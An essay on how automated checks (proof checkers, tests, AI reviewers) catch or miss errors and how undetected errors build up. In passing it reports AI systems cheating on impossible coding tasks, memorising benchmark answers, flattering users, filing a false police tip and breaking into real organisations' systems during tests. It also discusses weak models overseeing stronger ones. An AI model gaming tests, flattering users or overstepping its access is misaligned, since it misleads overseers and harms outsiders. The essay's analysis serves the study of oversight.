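People miss many errors even in work that takes seconds to test, which is a clear reason to have machines do more of the checking, since repetition doesn't bore them. But a proof checker needs an exact statement of what the work should achieve, and a set of tests needs worked examples, while an AI reviewer can use instructions written in ordinary prose. Machines can check more kinds of work when the instructions are less exact, but a pass is then weaker evidence that the work is correct.

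### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct. A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, theorems already proved, or axioms, which are statements the file assumes without proof.

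An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step, or by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so both tricks are easy to spot. The manual also distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to mislead by exploiting bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

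For these it recommends a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem without proving it, and the AI supplies a solution. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms. In its strictest mode it also runs the proof through several independently written kernels, so a false proof gets through only if a bug affects all of them.

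As Keles warned, a person still has to read the statement, which here is in the challenge file. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. Contradictory conditions like these are much harder to see in a long statement. On Lean Zulip, a forum for Lean's users, one contributor called generating challenge files automatically from an AI's work "an easy trap for correctness". If the AI's work misstated the question, both files would contain the same error and would still match.

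In 2026, this system was used in earnest to check AI-written proofs. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it. OpenAI published the Lean files, so others can check the mathematics without having to trust the company, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

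A person still has to check what the theorem covers. The official problem has four versions. In A and B, the claim to prove is that the flow always stays smooth, and in C and D, that it can break down. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Someone who had heard only that fluids can "blow up" might have expected a proof without an outside force. Lean confirms the proof of version C, but a reader has to know that this version includes a force and decide whether that matters.

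In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that Lean's role has changed quickly. Large formal proofs used to need teams of volunteers, but AI now writes the Lean code. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem shortly before the Navier–Stokes announcement, few people took much notice. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a related result because its Lean check hadn't finished.

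A commenter on John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated that the computing for OpenAI's formalisation cost $1 million to $2 million. That is a lot for one check, but later readers can repeat the check for almost nothing. Another commenter discussed uses outside mathematics, such as security policies and contracts written as software. People have to choose the right statement to prove there too, but the commenter adds that cheaper proofs make the statement easier to revise. For example, a payments company might prove that no transfer creates money, notice that the statement doesn't cover refunds, and try a revised version the same afternoon.

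Proof checkers can't check most work because nobody can state its goal exactly. For example, nobody can write a theorem whose proof would show that a lesson was clear or that a care plan suited the patient.

### Why passing tests isn't the same as doing good work

Software tests need only examples of what a program should do, so people can write them for far more work. But the examples can be wrong as well as incomplete. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard benchmark for AI models that write code, contains 500 real problems from Python projects. The model sees a description of each problem but not the tests that will grade its solution.

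OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests required a function name, "get_annotation", that the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.

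The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for a strong model. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A programmer who failed all of these and solved every other problem would score 84%, and the best AI model had already reached 80.9%. Models could also pass unfair tests if they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included the required setting from the software's release notes.

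OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken too. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some tests were too weak to catch incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

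Even fair tests can let through work that an expert would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed some human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

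The newest model in that study dates from late 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to feedback, so current systems may do much better. The 68% also means that maintainers turned down about a third of the work their own projects had once approved.

FrontierCode is a benchmark meant to turn more of the maintainers' judgement into a test. Cognition, which sells an AI programmer, had maintainers write the grading criteria for their own projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The benchmark runs ordinary tests and checks whether a change touches more of the program than it should. It also runs the tests the AI wrote on the original faulty code, where they ought to fail. An AI reviewer grades qualities such as readability.

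In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning message through a single new function. It sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines separately. The user sees the same warning either way, so no test of the program's current behavior would catch the mistake. But if a programmer later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of that warning will go there.

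Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, tests for more thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code that the request didn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 a few weeks later. These figures average partial marks, with a zero for any solution that fails an essential requirement, so they aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would accept.

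Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version. The same tasks can be used to test every new model, but a company that wants one change to its booking system can't reuse the work in this way. FrontierCode therefore doesn't much reduce the work of checking everyday programming.

An AI system may also interfere with the tests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. An AI has less reason to cheat on ordinary tasks, but a supervisor should still keep the tests where the AI can't edit them.

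### How AI reviewers compare with experts

An AI reviewer is a language model that judges another system's work, often against a rubric. It can judge contracts, reports and medical advice, which have no tests to run. But a rubric is hard to get right. Lu and colleagues had each author try to earn high marks with a deliberately bad solution, then write a good but unusual one to see whether the rubric failed it. Authors also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores were properly spread out. A law firm could run similar checks with a few old contracts before trusting an AI reviewer with new ones.

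How often AI graders agree with experts varies by field, though studies measure agreement differently. On office work, GDPval's automated grader agreed with professionals almost as often as a second professional did. In *HealthBench* (2025), Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model marking health advice against doctors' criteria agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues found weaker agreement in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2025), where experts chose the better of two answers. AI judges made the same choice 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, while chance would give 50%. It is probably easier to judge whether an answer mentions calling an ambulance than whether it is better overall than another.

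OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared AI reviewers with experts at finding faults in the tests themselves, which is an unusually hard job. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by opening files and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before looking at the AI's analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249.

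The biggest disagreement was over tests that missed part of the requested feature. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with only 4.1% for the agents' route. As with the deleted passages in Litvak's psychology papers, the AI reviewers were weakest at noticing what was missing. We can also learn little from the comparison about the other 445 tasks, because the filter had already set them aside.

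AI reviewers raise false alarms too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents contain an error, and the reviewer catches 40 of them but flags 10% of the sound documents. It will flag 135 documents, of which 95 are sound. A person who reads only the flagged documents saves a lot of time, but most of the warnings will be wrong, and the person may start to ignore them.

### When producer and reviewer make the same mistakes

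If a producer gets 5% of items wrong and an independent reviewer misses 20% of the errors, 1% of the finished work is still wrong (0.05 × 0.20). If the reviewer instead shares some of the producer's blind spots and misses 60% of the errors, 3% is still wrong. This reviewer would score just as well as the independent one if tested only on errors outside those blind spots.

Extra reviewers help much less in the second case. Suppose half of the errors are in a blind spot that every reviewer shares, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest. That gives the 60% miss rate, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. With more reviewers of the same kind, the share of work that is still wrong is as follows:

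| Number of reviewers | No shared blind spot | Half the errors in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 2.52% |

However many reviewers the firm adds, the figure in the last column never falls below 2.5%.

Language models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The result suggests that the models' errors aren't independent, but it doesn't mean that an AI reviewer would miss 60% of another model's errors, because reviewing an answer differs from answering the question. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025),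 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI review could mislead a whole economy about the quality of its work. In their model, a firm uses whichever check is cheaper, a human expert or an AI reviewer, and the AI reviewer gets cheaper as computing power grows. Firms can therefore afford to check more work, so the measured share of work that is checked may look stable. But if the reviewer shares the producer's failures, the true quality of the work can fall.

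Suppose a firm produces 10,000 reports, and 5% of the drafts are wrong. People check 6,000 of them, after which 1% of the checked reports are still wrong, so the firm sends out 260 bad reports, or 2.6%. Output then doubles. People still check 6,000, and an AI reviewer with shared blind spots checks another 6,000, leaving 3% of that second group wrong. The firm still checks 60% of its reports, but it now sends out 640 bad ones, or 3.2%.

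Without the AI reviewer, though, it would have sent out 760. The AI check was useful, but it shouldn't have been counted as equal to a human one. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared failures are severe, so their model can't show how often AI checking would be worse than no checking. That could happen if a firm dismissed its human reviewers or released riskier work because the checked share looked high.

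The usual proposals for reducing the overlap between a model's errors and its reviewer's are to use different models, give reviewers tools, and have systems cross-examine each other. Different models probably help, but Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Tools seem more promising. A reviewer that looks up an invented legal citation in a database will find that the case doesn't exist, even if the same company made both models. Running code or comparing a figure with the bank's records has the same advantage, because the result doesn't depend on either model's assessment.

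### Helping a weaker judge supervise a stronger system

Cross-examination is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones. The simplest method is critique, where one model points out flaws for a person to confirm, much as Christiano suggested. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

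In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. However, the judges mainly lacked information, which quotations could supply. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found mixed results when AI judges could already see everything the debaters could.

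Help of this kind seems to weaken as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the weaker player roughly a one in ten chance of winning, overseers succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and about 10% when looking for malicious code. These were games between models, so the exact rates probably don't apply to office work.

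A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent can't find the false step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate to prevent this and proved that it works under certain assumptions. One assumption is, roughly, that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the judge's estimates.

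Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones that people can check separately. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this probably won't be enough to judge whether a powerful AI system is safe. Some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on a small model shows about a large one, will still need judgement. Somebody also has to combine the answers, which may all depend on the same assumption.

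Suppose ten studies each find a system safe, and each had a 30% chance of finding it safe even if it were dangerous. If the studies are independent, a dangerous system would pass all ten about six times in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that makes any system look safe, a dangerous system would pass all ten at least 10% of the time. A reviewer who checked every study carefully and found nothing wrong could still be far too confident that the system is safe.

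The paper also predicts that AI research will contain errors that people find harder to see. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, as happens with contracts drafted to satisfy a checklist. Some mistakes may also look strange to a human reviewer, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could let the model under test know it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments would expose many such errors, but here, as with the electricity grid, waiting for the outcome could be dangerous.

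The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and it concerns an extreme case. A merger adviser's work also has no clear criteria, but bad advice usually ruins one company at most. The paper also proposes a useful test for ordinary professions, in which beginners judge work that experts can judge reliably, and the test measures how much critique or debate improves the beginners' verdicts. A law firm could run this test by having trainees review contracts that its partners have already reviewed.

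### Which occupations gain most

The matches below are rough judgements based on how exactly people can say what they want and whether the reviewer can consult something other than another model's opinion.

| Check | Occupations that gain most | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Mathematicians, cryptographers, designers of chips and safety-critical software | Whether the statement says what they meant |
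| Tests and reconciliations | Programmers, payroll clerks, bookkeepers, data analysts | Cases the tests leave out, and whether the tests are fair |
| AI reviewer with tools | Paralegals, fact-checkers, auditors, medical record clerks | Omissions, and sources that are real but don't support the claim |
| AI reviewer without tools | Customer service staff, copy editors, translators | Mistakes the models share, and whether the result suits its reader |

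Programmers probably gain most overall, because they can use all of these checks on the same piece of work. Mathematicians gain more per proof, but there are few of them.

Translating a text back into its original language would catch a missing paragraph, but it can miss a mistranslated word. In *Who verifies the verification systems?*, solresol goes too far in saying that translations are easy to verify because software can translate them back. If a model translated "a light suitcase" into Finnish as a brightly coloured one, the same model might turn the Finnish back into "a light suitcase", hiding the error. A publisher would still want someone who reads Finnish to check the translation.

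Therapists, senior managers and merger advisers gain least from automated checking. An AI reviewer can find contradictions in a manager's reorganisation plan or errors in its figures for last year's costs, but it has no better way than the manager to find out whether the plan will work.

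## Where undetected errors build up

People, tests and AI reviewers all miss some errors, so work containing errors goes into use. Some are found quickly. If a shop's website stops taking payments, customers will complain within hours, so few errors of this kind are undetected at any one time. But a bad assumption in a pension forecast might go unnoticed for ten years, and the forecasters may add several more in that time.

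### The stock of errors in use

The number of undetected errors in use grows when new ones get past the checks and shrinks when somebody finds old ones. Once the two flows balance, the number is

stock = outputs per week × error rate × share missed × average weeks to discovery

The same arithmetic gives the number of customers in a shop. If two people enter every minute and stay for ten minutes on average, about 20 are inside.

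Suppose a firm produces 1,000 reports a week and 2% of them contain an error. The firm checks 60% of its reports, and the checks catch 70% of the errors in them. It therefore catches 42% of all errors (0.6 × 0.7), and the other 58%, or 11.6 a week, go into use. Then the number of reports doubles, and the firm hires too few extra checkers, so it checks only 40% of the reports.

| | Errors escaping each week | Stock if discovery takes 2 weeks | Stock if discovery takes 150 weeks |
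|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reports, 60% checked | 11.6 | 23 | 1,740 |
| 2,000 reports, 40% checked | 28.8 | 58 | 4,320 |

Both stocks grow about two and a half times, which adds about 35 errors when discovery is quick and 2,580 when it is slow. Catalini and colleagues describe unverified AI output as hidden debt. That description fits the slow case well, because the firm gets the reports now and somebody has to deal with the errors years later.

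The number of errors a firm discovers is a poor guide to how many remain undetected. Once errors come to light as fast as they escape, a firm with 1,740 undetected errors and a firm with 23 can both discover 11.6 a week. The number is even more misleading in the early years. If every error took exactly 150 weeks to surface, a firm would discover none for nearly three years, and its manager might conclude that the AI system makes no mistakes. Growth also hides the problem, because if output doubles every year, errors that surface after 150 weeks date from when the firm produced about a seventh as much.

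A large stock of undetected errors doesn't always do much harm. An error in a slide that nobody opens again does none, while a wrong tax code costs somebody money every month. People also stop using some work before anyone finds the errors in it, so strictly the last term in the formula is the average time until somebody finds the error or stops relying on the work.

### How long frauds last

Fraud investigators keep some of the best records of how long problems take to discover. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, though the time varied by type of fraud.

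| Type of fraud | Median time to detection |
|---|---|
| Theft of cash on hand | 9 months |
| Payroll fraud | 13 months |
| Billing fraud | 14 months |
| False expense claims | 18 months |
| Falsified financial statements | 24 months |

Payroll is some of the easiest office work to check, yet half of the payroll frauds lasted about a year or longer. When a fraud uses an invented employee, no real worker is there to complain about the pay, so discovery seems to depend partly on whether anyone who can see the error is harmed by it.

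The stock formula uses the mean time to discovery, which is longer than the median. A third of the frauds ended within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. The mean is about 18 months if we take the middle of each range that ACFE reports and assume that the longest frauds averaged seven years. On the same assumptions, frauds that last more than two years are 22% of the cases but about 60% of the frauds under way on any given day. Longer frauds also caused larger losses, with a median of $40,000 for those that ended within six months and $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years.

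Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, who may have seen a colleague do something odd. When an AI system makes an honest mistake, employees have no such colleague to report, but customers and suppliers, who sent about a third of the tips, would still have reason to complain. Frauds detected by automated monitoring had lasted 7 months, while those found by external auditors had lasted 18. The two methods may catch different frauds, so this doesn't prove that monitoring would have ended the longer ones sooner.

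Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, while those by ordinary employees lasted 8. This fits the earlier suggestion that senior people's work is harder to check, but it could also be because executives can override the checks.

These figures describe frauds that somebody eventually found. The recorded cases cost a total of $3.4 billion. ACFE also estimates that fraud costs more than $5.5 trillion worldwide each year, based on applying the examiners' estimate of a 5% loss of revenue to world output. The worldwide figure is mostly opinion, and it would be hard to do much better because undetected frauds can't be surveyed.

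Honest mistakes are often harder to date than frauds. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet can last as long as the spreadsheet, since each month's user may start from last month's file. A doctor's missed diagnosis may come to light only if the patient gets worse. Audit regulators reopen audits and find faults in them, but they choose which ones to reopen, so the results don't show how common faults are across all audits. Gan points out that the number of scientific retractions depends on how often papers have faults, how likely people are to detect the faults and how quickly they do so, and whether anyone then takes formal action. A rise in retractions could therefore come from a change in any of the three.

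### Invented cases in court

Invented legal citations are unusually easy to detect. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Since April 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin has collected court decisions about such filings in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

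The quarterly count has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He mostly credits better AI models and tools.

A delay in finding cases may explain some of this fall. The 2026 counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 712 when 2026 began. If the two totals are comparable, more than 200 older cases were found later, an increase of about a third. A similar increase would bring the third quarter of 2026 to about 500 cases and eliminate the decline up to that point. The fourth quarter still looks low, because 117 cases in 54 days is a pace of about 200 a quarter. So part of the decline is probably real, but it's too early to say how much.

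False citations in court filings surface because the opposing lawyer gains by exposing them, the judge reads both sides' arguments, and either of them can look up the cited case. A company that buys a strategy memo usually has no opponent looking for mistakes in it.

The errors that come to light also depend on whose work is checked. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 British entries, some only suspected or disputed, up from the two or three Lee knew of in February 2025. People without lawyers account for 64% and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that this doesn't show which group makes more errors. One judge called for "extreme caution" with submissions from people who represent themselves, and judges who follow that advice will find more of those people's mistakes.

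### Invented references in papers and reports

Researchers can search for invented references in scientific papers on a much larger scale, because a program can look up each one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match any database because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the study counted only the increase in failures since language models became common. It estimates that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data stop in August, and the estimate assumes the trend continued for the rest of the year.

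Zhao and colleagues also measured the share of invented references that went undetected, which is rarely measured outside experiments. On arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, 78.8% got past the moderators. This is understandable because the moderators don't set out to check references, but journals have less of an excuse. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology papers from first posting to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

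Experts in AI miss invented references too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, at least 50 of which contained invented citations that three to five reviewers had missed. Any of the reviewers could have looked up the references, but a paper may have dozens, and reviewers have other things to check.

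Few people have a reason to correct the reference list of a published paper, so false references could easily stay in use for decades. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist may do little harm itself, but it shows that the author cited something they hadn't read, which is more worrying because they may not have read the real papers either.

Reports outside science have had similar trouble. Zhao and colleagues point to fake citations in a prominent US government report on children's health. KPMG, one of the world's largest consultancies, had the same problem in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*). As in court, an outsider can find these errors without knowing much about the subject, but would have had far more trouble judging whether KPMG's advice was any good.

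### A false tip to the police

An AI agent can also make mistakes that leave no faulty document behind. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there saying it might have information.

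Anthropic told the police about Claude's false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage to the investigation, but they called the delay "unacceptable", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

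Anthropic took about as long to notice a more serious problem, which was that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three such incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic says the earliest happened in April and the review started on 23 July. It began looking only after a similar incident at OpenAI.

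An error can stay undetected for months because it is rare, even when the evidence is on file. Anyone who read the right log would have seen at once that a model had written to the police or entered another company's computers. But reading 141,000 logs at one minute each would take 2,350 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and would turn up three incidents.

### What the known cases leave out

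Known AI errors come mostly from work that people can check, so the number of known errors in a profession is a poor measure of how many its members make. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. A free online search catches an invented case. A careful read catches a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point, and a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, catches a case that another court has overturned. Catching a weak argument or a needless concession requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

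Suppose that lawyers submit 1,000 invented citations and 1,000 bad arguments, and that courts notice 90% of the citations and 2% of the arguments. A list of known cases will then contain 900 invented citations and 20 bad arguments. These numbers are made up, but bad arguments certainly occur. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these mistakes can read like ordinary legal writing.

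Charlotin concludes from his database that hallucinations aren't a major problem, since there aren't many cases "all things considered". That is reasonable for invented citations, given how many documents courts receive, but it would be a mistake to extend it to AI errors in law generally. It would also be a mistake to compare professions by their known failures. Lawyers have a public list of thousands of AI failures and management consultants have a handful of embarrassing news stories, but one would expect this difference even if the consultants made more mistakes.

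Zhao and colleagues argue that invented facts are probably more common in government reports, medical notes and company records than in science, because science has better indexes and more layers of review. They didn't measure this. Weaker checks probably let a larger share of errors survive, but the number of errors also depends on how much people in those fields use AI and how carefully they read its output.

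### How errors spread

Errors build up faster when people base new work on old work. If each figure has a 2% chance of being wrong, a report that uses 20 independent figures has a 33% chance of including at least one wrong one (1 − 0.98²⁰). Anyone who uses that report as a source may pass the error on.

Suppose that each undetected error leads to r further errors, on average, before someone finds it. If r is below 1, each original error eventually produces a total of

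1 / (1 − r)

errors, including itself. For example, if people copy an error once a year on average and someone finds it after six months, r is 0.5 and the total is 2. If discovery takes 11 months, r is about 0.9 and the total is about 12. If it takes more than a year, the number keeps growing until people stop copying. This assumes that someone has to find each copy separately, which is often true, because the person who corrects a report seldom knows everyone who has used it.

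Invented references already spread like this to some extent, because authors copy references from earlier papers. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists. An author who looks up such a reference may find the entry and conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues also treated a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so they could have counted a false reference as valid if enough people had copied it. This is one reason their estimate may be too low.

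Errors can also build up through AI training. Developers train language models on published papers, so a later model may learn an earlier model's fabrications. Cao connects this to "model collapse", in which repeated training on model-written text makes a model lose some of the variety in the original data. Cao argues that as careful human work becomes harder to tell from cheap AI work, buyers stop paying extra for the human work and the supply of new human text shrinks.

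Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on research at Stanford University, that the newest models almost never invent references. Contaminated training data evidently hasn't prevented this improvement. Developers can check a model's references against a database, but they have no equally simple way to remove a plausible false claim about a real paper.

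### Errors that repeat across users

When many people do a job separately, they mostly make different mistakes. One payroll clerk may misread an overtime rule that a clerk at another company reads correctly. If both companies use the same AI system, it may misread the rule for both of them and for thousands of others.

Suppose 10,000 employers each have a 1% chance of getting the rule wrong. If their errors are independent, about 100 will get it wrong, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. If they all depend on one system that has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but a regulator could cope with 100 mistaken employers every year much more easily than with 10,000 at once.

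Systematic errors have one advantage, which is that only one of the 10,000 employers has to notice and report the mistake for the supplier to correct it for everyone. This should shorten the time to discovery if users report problems and the supplier takes them seriously. But an employer who notices one odd payslip may correct it by hand without reporting it. Comparing results with another company won't reveal the mistake if both use the same system, because their figures will agree.

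Some systematic errors can't be seen in any single output. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references named real researchers, those researchers had published 68.8% more papers than researchers named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent researchers. Each of these real references is correct and would pass a look-up, but together they could shift credit away from less famous researchers. Authors who rely heavily on AI might have favoured famous names anyway, so AI may not have caused this skew.

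Flattery is even harder to spot. Gubailovsky reports that nearly half of the known language-model weaknesses the Stanford researchers studied had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three had got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. If thousands of managers ask an AI system about their favourite plans, each may get a review that is slightly too kind. Each review could look sensible, and the managers are unlikely to complain.

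### When AI finds old errors

AI also helps people find errors in work that is already in use. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used AI models, according to The Next Web. Zhao and colleagues' search is another example, since no team could have looked up 111 million references by hand.

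An audit can remove part of the stock at once. In the earlier illustration, an audit that found half of the 1,740 errors would leave 870. If the firm never repeated the audit, the stock would return towards 1,740 over the next few years. If regular audits cut the average time to discovery from 150 weeks to 30, the stock would settle at 348, even though as many errors escaped each week as before.

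These audits work best where someone can confirm what the AI reports. Cao gives the example of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. In 2025, about 20% of the security reports the project received were AI-generated, and the share of all reports that described a real flaw fell to about 5%. The volunteers who maintain cURL had to sort through these reports, but they could test each claim against the code. By contrast, if an AI system reported that a ten-year-old merger memo had misjudged the market, a partner would need most of a day to check the claim and might still be unsure.

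Finding an error also doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it properly. In June 2026 Masnick reported that lawyers for a US campaign group, caught citing invented cases, had filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired a firm's AI subcommittee and learned that the quotations in a court filing didn't exist. The firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. In correcting the filing, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left in the inaccurate account of the cases.

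## Whether there will be enough people able to check

When an audit finds a possible error in old work, a person usually has to decide whether the error is real. Most people who can do that learned by doing the work themselves. A partner who reviews merger memos spent years writing them and having them sent back, so they know where a tired analyst is likely to have guessed. If AI systems write the memos, the next generation of partners may not get that practice.

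Junior work is especially easy for AI to take over, because much of it is easily checked, and AI learns that kind of work best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI may be automating the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that once justified hiring juniors. If so, AI will take over the tasks juniors learn from well before it can do the senior work those tasks prepare them for.

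### How fewer juniors become fewer checkers

Gan models this with two equations. The first follows one person's skill at judging work:

skill next year = (1 − a) × skill this year + learning from practice

Here a is the share of skill that fades in a year, and the learning depends on how much of the work the person still does. The second equation counts senior people:

seniors next year = (1 − d) × seniors this year + μ × juniors who started L years earlier

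d is the share of seniors who leave each year, μ is the share of juniors who become senior, and L is how many years that takes. A profession's capacity to check is the number of seniors times their average skill, so if both fall by 10%, capacity falls by 19%.

Gan's illustration sets d at 3.3%. Suppose L is ten years and a profession has 1,000 seniors, with 33 juniors promoted each year to replace those who leave. The profession then starts hiring 20% fewer juniors. For ten years the number of seniors doesn't change. After that, only about 26 juniors are ready for promotion each year, and the number of seniors slowly falls towards 800. It reaches 900, the halfway point, about 21 years after the decline begins and 31 years after the hiring cut.

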